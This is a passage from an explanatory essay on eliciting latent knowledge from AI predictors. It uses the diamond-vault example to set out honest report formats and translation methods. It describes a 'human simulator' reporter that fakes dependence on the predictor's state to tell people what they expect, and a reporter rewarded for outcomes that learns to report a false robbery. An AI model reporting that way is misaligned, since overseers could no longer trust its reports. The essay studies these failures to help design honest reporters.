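The forecasts also limit how much a network can have lost, before anyone tries to read its state. Let *L* be the number of bits per video by which its forecasts of the flash fall short of the best possible. Then

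H(marked ball | state) ≤ *L* / *f*

because no forecast made from the state can do better than the state's information about the ball allows. If *f* is 0.1 and the network is within 0.001 bits of the best forecast, its state is missing at most 0.01 bits about which ball is which. If a probe then fails to find the answer, the probe is at fault. This gives researchers a way to check their methods on networks that certainly have the concept before they rely on the same methods to show that another network lacks it.

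Researchers could next examine networks for which *f* is zero or very small. For each video, they would make a twin that differs only in which ball the light marks. Comparing the network's states for the two videos would reveal any trace of the marked ball, without anyone having to guess how the network stores it. Most networks would show some trace, because transformers and similar models rarely give two inputs exactly the same state. Researchers would therefore compare the network with an untrained one, and with a probe of the same size that reads the video directly. If the marked ball is no easier to identify from the trained network's state than from the untrained network's state or the video, training has not produced the concept.

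To test whether the network uses the information, they would transfer the part of the state that differs between the twins from one to the other, then see whether the forecast flash moves to the other ball. In a network trained without flashes, they could first train only the final layer to predict the flash from a few examples. If that layer learned quickly and still worked for longer videos and more crowded scenes, the network had kept track of the ball even though its original forecasts didn't depend on it. If the procedure failed on this network but worked on the one for which *f* was 1, that would be good evidence that a successful predictor lacked usable information for answering an ordinary question about identity.

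A video of balls still favours human concepts, because balls look like separate objects. A second version could show the network only the number of live cells in each block of the Game of Life and ask it where a particular glider has gone. A third could use readings from chemical or electrical sensors, chosen without regard to the objects people would see in the same place. If networks tracked lasting objects in all three when the forecasts depended on them, that would be much stronger evidence that prediction leads to human concepts than another success with photographs or text.

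## What an honest report could be in each case

Suppose the experiment with the two balls turns up a network that forecasts well but has no usable information about which ball the light marked. People will still ask which ball it was, and a reporter has to give some reply. "50%" is a fair reply if the network has lost track of the ball. It misleads if the state contains the answer and the reporter can't read it, or if the question has no answer at all. So the form of an honest report depends on why translation failed:

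| What went wrong | An honest report | A misleading one |
|---|---|---|
| The state leaves the answer open | A probability, and what information is missing | A plain yes or no |
| The state records the answer, but no forecast depends on it | The recorded answer, with a warning that training never corrected it | The same answer without the warning |
| Several translations fit and disagree | The answer under each translation | Whichever answer people expect |
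| The question assumes something false | A correction, and the answer to a nearby question | "No" |
| A translator exists but is out of reach | "Unknown to this reporter" | A forecast of what people would conclude |

### Saying what is missing

In the two-camera vault, both cameras show a diamond in 99% of scenes. Thieves have faked both pictures in about one of every 99 of those scenes. If the predictor's state holds only the content of the pictures, then when both show a diamond, the best available answer to "Is the diamond there?" is a probability of 98/99, or about 99%.

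That figure is right only for the mix of scenes it came from. The SmartVault's search for good-looking videos changes the mix. Suppose a faked video always looks perfect, while a scene without a theft looks perfect only one time in ten. Among the perfect-looking videos, the chance that the diamond is there falls to

(0.98 × 0.1) / (0.98 × 0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

If honest scenes look perfect only one time in a hundred, the probability falls to 49%. The report could instead state what is missing, which is that nothing in the state distinguishes a real diamond from a fake that both cameras show as real. That statement stays true however hard the search optimizes, and from it the owner can see that the next step is to send someone to weigh the stone.

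When no forecast depends on a record, the report needs a different warning. The reporter can state what the record contains and how often such records have matched the truth in scenes that people could check. People then have to judge whether the present scene resembles those scenes.

When translations compete, the reporter can give an answer under each one. For the two gliders that collide, it can say what happened to each glider under each rule for survival. This takes a few extra words and leaves the choice of rule to the people who asked.

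### Questions that assume something false

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on questions uses Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel's definition of presupposition: a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. For example, asking who was president of the USA in 1978 presupposes that the country had exactly one president that year. Someone who denies the presupposition gives a "corrective answer", which most theorists don't count as a direct answer. A reporter that can return only yes or no therefore can't reply honestly to a question whose presupposition is false, so its designers need to give it a way to correct the question.

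Suppose the vault has contained a glass copy for a year, and the owner asks, "Does the diamond in the vault have a scratch?" If the answer is "no", the owner will believe that the vault contains an unscratched diamond. "There is no diamond in the vault, and the glass copy has no scratch" avoids this. What the owner will infer matters more here than whether "no" is correct, which is disputed. Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions treats many sentences about nonexistent things as simply false, so on his theory "no" can be correct. *Presupposition* (Rumfitt, 1998) describes P. F. Strawson's view that "Kepler died in misery" would be neither true nor false if Kepler had never existed.

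The second half of that reply answers a nearby question. For identical particles, a nearby question is how many are in each box. The reporter has to state which question it is answering, or people will take the reply as an answer to their own. It also has to choose a question that serves their purpose. If someone has replaced a diamond's atoms one by one, a jeweller who asks whether it is the same diamond may want to know its value, while the police want to know whether anyone carried anything out of the building.

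### When the reporter can't read the answer

If a trapdoor function scrambles the state, the answer still exists, but the reporter has no feasible way to extract it. The honest report is that the answer is unknown to the reporter. The report could also include the base rate, labelled as such. Unlike lost information, the answer could still be recovered with a key or much more computation, so people may have reason to keep looking.

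A reporter could instead act as a human simulator, which can look very accurate in testing without reading the answer from the state. Checking that the answers depend on the state doesn't expose this, because a reporter can use the predictor's state as a "random seed", as the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes. The reporter predicts which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, then uses the digits of the state to pick one, as a program uses a seed to pick a random number. If people would put the chance of a theft at 10%, the reporter describes a theft for about a tenth of states. Its answers vary with the state and sound definite, but they contain nothing that the predictor computed about the vault.

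A better test uses videos that fooled people until later evidence showed what had happened. A reporter that predicts people's opinions will repeat their original mistake. The test can't cover thefts that nobody ever discovers, and a reporter could pass it by learning to predict the opinions of better-informed people instead.

A forecast of opinion isn't dishonest if the reporter labels it as one. "People who watch this video will conclude that the diamond is safe" may be true and useful, but it is a different claim from "the diamond is safe."

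### ARC's border cases

Christiano and colleagues limit the reporter to questions that already mean something to people, and they require that the answers be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. They call this "narrow" elicitation, and it excludes disputes about definitions and explanations of new concepts.

They think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI systems can keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. And if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so nobody needs to settle the question. That conclusion doesn't always hold, since a patient might choose to have damaged neurons replaced with tiny devices, and people could disagree about whether the patient was still alive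 and healthy without anything having gone wrong. But avoiding such cases would err on the side of caution.

The restriction protects the ability to ask why things look normal. A video of healthy people usually has a simple cause: the people are healthy and the camera works. It could also come from a camera pointed at a moving picture, from automata built to look like people, or from actors paid to look happy. Christiano and colleagues note that these alternatives all look normal only because someone did extra work to make them look that way. A reporter has to distinguish the simple cause from the alternatives, even if it can't explain how they work.

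This gives a way to handle the chair that someone sat on a minute ago. Suppose that between 7:05 and 7:06 someone replaced it piece by piece with matching parts. People may disagree about whether it is still the same chair. But it looks the same because someone chose matching parts, and it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The reporter can leave the question of identity open and still report the replacement. It can do the same for the diamond whose atoms someone swapped.

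The case of tiny machines in people's neurons is harder. Alice asks Bob for a random number from 1 to 10, and he says "7" because machines in his brain affected the electric field in a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people don't expect a better one and don't understand the detailed chemistry of neurons either. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People do have an explanation for this answer, that Bob knows it and is inclined to give it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and computes the word for him, it would be wrong to say he answered "Paris" because he learned it at school.

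The last case is a strawberry that an AI has made from scratch and put on a plate. It is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so Christiano and colleagues suggest asking where it came from instead of requiring an answer to "Is that really a strawberry?" An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. Nobody would dispute that that early plant was a strawberry plant. The artificial strawberry has no such history. If people couldn't understand how the AI made it, the best explanation they could get might be "something beyond your ken happened".

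### "Something beyond your ken"

The reply "something beyond your ken" can warn of tampering, even though it looks like an evasion. If the owner asks why the camera shows a diamond, the ordinary explanation is that a diamond is in front of it. The reply rules this out, so the owner can reject the plan without learning anything more.

The reply alone doesn't show whether the outcome is good or bad. The vault might protect the diamond by a method nobody understands, or a thief might use such a method to fake the picture. Christiano and colleagues expect a reporter to distinguish these cases, because people understand the difference between a diamond that is there and one that isn't. So the reporter should still say whether the diamond is there, and use "beyond your ken" only in place of the explanation. It could say "The diamond is there, but how the vault kept it there is beyond your ken"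 or "The diamond is gone, and why the camera shows one is beyond your ken."

The warning disappears where people had no explanation to begin with. For Bob's 7, the reporter can't distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone could exploit this. Their example is a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has chosen so that the viewer decides, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. No step looks wrong to the viewer. They propose comparing many advertisements that would have seemed equally harmless beforehand, rather than asking the reporter to notice the manipulation. If the viewer ends up wanting paperclips after only one of them, that conclusion shouldn't carry much weight. They call this their current best guess, and it requires the AI to predict what would have happened in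 each case, which may itself be an open problem.

Overuse would also make the reply worthless. Suppose one plan in 1,000 involves tampering that people can't understand, and the reporter gives the reply for every such plan but also for 20% of harmless ones, because the vault's machinery is too complicated to explain. Then only about one reply in 200 is about real tampering, and the owner will learn to ignore them. Rejecting every plan that gets the reply would be safer, but the owner would lose many of the complicated defences that were the reason for using an AI.

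Training could encourage the reporter to overuse "beyond your ken". Christiano and colleagues suggest counting an answer as wrong only if it is unambiguously worse than some alternative, to avoid punishing honest answers that people merely fail to understand. By that standard, "beyond your ken" would hardly ever count as wrong in a confusing scene. Trainers can mark it wrong in simple scenes where the ordinary explanation is correct, but in complicated scenes they have to hope that the reporter generalises well. It would help to reserve the phrase for cases where it overturns an explanation that people would otherwise accept. People have no ordinary explanation for why the vault's fortieth actuator moved, so being unable to understand that movement is no cause for alarm.

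Even a perfectly reliable warning may leave people helpless. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines people who serve ants and are allowed only to inform them. The people can tell the ants where food and predators are, though some ants still can't get away in time. But the people can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus destroys the colonies. The story suggests that it's possible to communicate locations despite an enormous gap between minds, which is encouraging for reports on where the diamond is. But a warning that a colony will die doesn't help ants that have no concept of infection and so can't ask what to do about it. Narrow reports are more useful for rejecting bad plans than for finding good ones.

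### Reference to the nearest real thing

People often use words for things that don't exist quite as they imagine, and a reporter can sometimes broaden the meaning of those words to cover what does exist. In another of ARC's cases, an AI represents flu as caused by viruses, while its questioners believe the cause is miasma, or bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma in the room.

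The philosopher David Lewis, building on an idea of Frank Ramsey's, proposed defining the terms of a theory by the role the theory gives them. To apply this to miasma, write down what people believe about it and replace the word with a variable:

There is something that hangs in the air around the sick, makes those who breathe it ill, explains why people who met fall ill together, and comes from rotting matter.

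"Miasma" then refers to whatever fits this description. Nothing fits all of it, but Lewis allowed a close enough fit to count. Airborne flu viruses fit the first three conditions, so the reporter can say that miasma was present, and Christiano and colleagues want that answer too. If a terrorist had looked up the guest list and poisoned each guest separately, the pattern of illness would be the same. But the poison fits none of the conditions about air, and Christiano and colleagues think the reporter should say that miasma was not the cause. They would not count a failure here heavily against a training method, since the theory of miasma is too vague to settle many questions.

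Nearest-fit reference can mislead people who act on a report. Someone who hears that miasma was present may clear away a rubbish heap, because miasma was supposed to come from rotting matter, the one condition that viruses don't meet. An honest reporter should mention where the fit fails whenever people are likely to act on that part of the description.

Some human concepts fit the AI's world model too poorly to be worth translating. Conitzer mentions people who care about what happens to ghosts, which is difficult for an AI that represents a world without ghosts. Creaking pipes may explain the noises at night, but they aren't the spirits of the dead, so the reporter should reject the presupposition that ghosts exist instead of describing the pipes as ghosts. No formula separates cases like ghosts from cases like miasma, because the boundary depends on which beliefs matter most to the people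 who use the word.

### Mapping one ontology onto another

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tries to find the nearest fit by calculation. The paper concerns an agent whose goal refers to states in its old model of the world and which then adopts a better model. If the new model lacks those states, the agent no longer has a well-defined goal, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. *Embedded Agency* (2019) takes up the problem and points out that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which don't line up perfectly with lower-level ones.

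De Blanc's solution uses a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a second function that maps back. A good pair of functions lets us use either model in place of the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back, we should get what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. A search program adjusts both functions to minimize the total mismatch.

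In the test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map that the program found was:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
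| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The goal carries over correctly, since the right end of one map corresponds to the right end of the other. Suppose, though, that the agent is in the middle square and someone with the old map asks, "Is it in square 2?" The translation gives about 50%, although the new model represents the agent's position exactly. The 50% comes from the old map's poor fit, so no further observation would change it. A reporter that gave only this number would wrongly suggest that information is missing. It would do better to say that the agent is between squares 2 and 3, in a square that the old map leaves out.

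De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The program also got stuck on several inferior maps, and the one above was the best of ten runs. A more basic problem for the vault is that the method compares states only by how they behave and ignores their names. If a diamond and a perfect fake lead to the same observations after every action, a map that swaps them scores as well as the right one. A glint that only the fake gives off would break the tie, provided both models include it.

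### Translation by matching beliefs

Another approach compares what messages lead a listener to believe. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, studied pairs of artificial agents that learn to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross a map without colliding. No dictionary exists for the numbers, so the researchers look at the situations in which an agent sends each message. They then choose the English phrase that would give a listener the most similar beliefs about the sender's situation. They measure the difference between a message *z* and a phrase *z*′ as the average, over the contexts in which someone might use them, of

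D( P(situation | *z*) ‖ P(situation | *z*′) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of beliefs agree.

"Translating Neuralese" uses a small example to explain why it matches beliefs and not actions. A listener has to pull one of two levers, depending on whether a hidden shape is large or small. The shape is either a large one with few sides, a large hexagon, or a small one with many sides. The speaker's language has a word for each shape, but the listener's has only "few" and "many". If the shape is the hexagon, "many" is true but leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull, while "few" is false but leads the listener to pull the right one. A translator that matched only actions would therefore choose the false word. If the three shapes are equally likely, "many" gives the hexagon a probability of one half, so the divergence between the speaker's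 belief and the listener's is one bit. "Few" gives the hexagon a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite, so a translator that matches beliefs chooses "many".

Reporters could have the same incentive. Suppose the predictor forecasts a dangerous gas leak in the vault, and the guards understand only "robbery" and "all clear". If trainers reward a reporter for good outcomes, it may learn to report a robbery because that makes the guards respond. This works once or twice, but afterwards nobody can trust a report of a robbery.

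Andreas and colleagues also prove that this kind of honesty loses the listener little reward when the languages match well. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence, measured with natural logarithms, is at most *D*, a rational listener loses at most √(2*D*) on average. When *D* is 0.02, this limit is 0.2. For the hexagon, where the listener lacks the right word, *D* is 0.69 and the limit exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

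The method beat the alternatives in tests, but by modest margins. In the driving game, a simulated human listener decided which of two situations a message came from. It was right 77% of the time with messages that people had written and 57% of the time with translations of the agents' messages, when guessing would give 50%. The method also needs to know which situations produced which messages. A game can supply this, but the owner of a vault has no list of undetected thefts to compare with the predictor's states.

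### Teaching people new concepts

When existing words can't express an AI's concepts, people might learn new ones. The most direct evidence comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero, which had taught itself to play far better than any person. From a given position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with inferior lines and searched for a direction in the network's state that separated them. They kept a direction only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn to use it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because human games accounted for them too well.

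Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without names or explanations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
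| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters' score rose from 25% to 47% after study. Results improved for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. If study had made no difference and each of the ten changes was equally likely to go either way, at least eight improvements would happen about 5% of the time. There was no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers also found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common. One grandmaster went from solving none to two out of four puzzles on a concept that involved provoking a weakness in the opponent's pawns and, in one puzzle, sacrificing the queen for a long-term advantage. People may therefore learn to use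 a concept before anyone can define it.

The same approach might help with the plans that repeatedly access one location in memory. Researchers could teach people to recognise the danger by showing them many of these plans, but the examples would have to include the outcomes. AlphaZero's evaluations were a reliable guide to good chess moves, whereas for the vault people would be learning from the predictor's output about when tampering occurs, and would learn its mistakes too.

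Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts, which would make the concepts easier to ask about. They accept that a long description in ordinary language may be possible for any concept, but compare this to describing a house every time one wants to mention it. New words could also guard against a bias. Calling the neuron that tracked positive reviews a "sentiment neuron" makes it easy to forget that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment, so they suggest writing sentiment_M for the machine's concept. Likewise, if a reporter reads in the state a concept that matches "diamond" in ordinary scenes but might include a good fake, it could report that there is a "diamond_M" on the pedestal.

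Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this on Gemma, a small language model. They added a new word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word, so that using it in a request produced a particular kind of answer, such as a single sentence. For seven simple concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the examples. They then asked the model what each word meant and replaced the word with its description. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap, which suggests that a model can often explain a concept it has learned only from examples.

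Asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack". No English speaker would understand a request for "a lack answer", but it cut the average length of Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also gave much shorter replies. Such words, which the researchers call machine-only synonyms, show that a translation can pass a test of its effects on machines and still tell people nothing. A reporter's explanations therefore need testing on people, for example by asking them to use a new word to predict what the system will do in unfamiliar scenes.

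### Reporting beliefs and reporting facts

Perfect translation would still leave the possibility that the predictor is wrong. Friedl and colleagues define honesty as accurately reporting one's beliefs about the world. On that definition a reporter can be honest and mistaken, as it was when it read the wrong intersection from the taxi model that had lost its place. For the plan that accesses one location in memory, and a video that shows the diamond in place, people could want any of three reports:

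- People who watch the video will put the chance that the diamond is safe at about 50%.
- The predictor's model puts the chance at about 2%.
- The diamond is gone.

The human simulator gives the first and the direct translator gives the second. To assert the third, someone also has to judge whether the predictor's model is right. Suppose the owner thinks it equally likely that memory access causes tampering, as the predictor's net implies, and that it has no effect, as the human net implies. The vault carries out the plan, and the real camera shows a diamond. This would happen about 50% of the time if the predictor's net is right and 2% of the time if the human one is, so the video itself is strong evidence for the predictor's net. A successful defence has a 1% chance under either. The owner should therefore put the chance that the diamond is safe at

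0.01 / (0.5 × 0.495 + 0.5 × 0.0199) ≈ 4%

The owner can do this calculation only if the reporter keeps the predictor's view separate from everything else. If the reporter gave a single figure that already mixed in human opinion, the owner couldn't see the disagreement or its cause. Separate reports also let people compare predictors. Two reporters attached to different predictors can both be honest and still disagree, in which case people know that at least one predictor is wrong.

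The owner ultimately wants to know about the diamond, not the predictor. Still, it is safer to ask for the predictor's estimate and a record of its reliability, and let people combine the two, than to reward the reporter for being right about the diamond. Trainers can reward correctness only where they know the truth, so such rewards would not rule out the human simulator. The reporter could also learn to override the predictor's estimates with its own guesses, discarding the information that made the predictor worth consulting.

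### One question in every case

The owner asks, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" In each case below, the camera shows what looks like a diamond.

| Situation | An honest reply |
|---|---|
| The predictor tracks the diamond, and nothing unusual has happened. | "Yes." |
| The forecast depends on a fake screen that hides an empty pedestal. | "No. The camera is filming a screen." |
| The plan repeatedly accesses one location in memory. | "Probably not. The predictor puts the chance at 2%." |
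| The predictor forecasts only the judges' scores. | "Its state doesn't distinguish a diamond from a good fake. The usual rate is 99%, but this plan may be unusual." |
| The state records a theft that affects no forecast. | "The record indicates a theft, but training never checked such records." |
| Someone has replaced the diamond's atoms one by one. | "A diamond is there, but someone has replaced all its atoms. Whether it is the same one depends on what you mean." |
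| The stone was glass from the beginning. | "There never was a diamond. The glass is still there." |
| The state holds the answer in encrypted form. | "Unknown. This reporter can't read that part of the state." |
| The vault protects the diamond by a method that people can't understand. | "Yes. How the vault does it is beyond your ken." |
| A thief has used such a method to take the diamond and fake the picture. | "No. Why the camera shows a diamond is beyond your ken." |

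A human simulator would reply "yes", or something close to it, in nearly all of these cases, because the video looks the same in each. A "yes" is therefore weak evidence until the reporter has also given the other replies when they were correct. The owner can stage some of the cases, for example by putting glass on the pedestal or hiding it behind a screen without telling the people who label the videos. Nobody can stage the last case, because that would require understanding the method.
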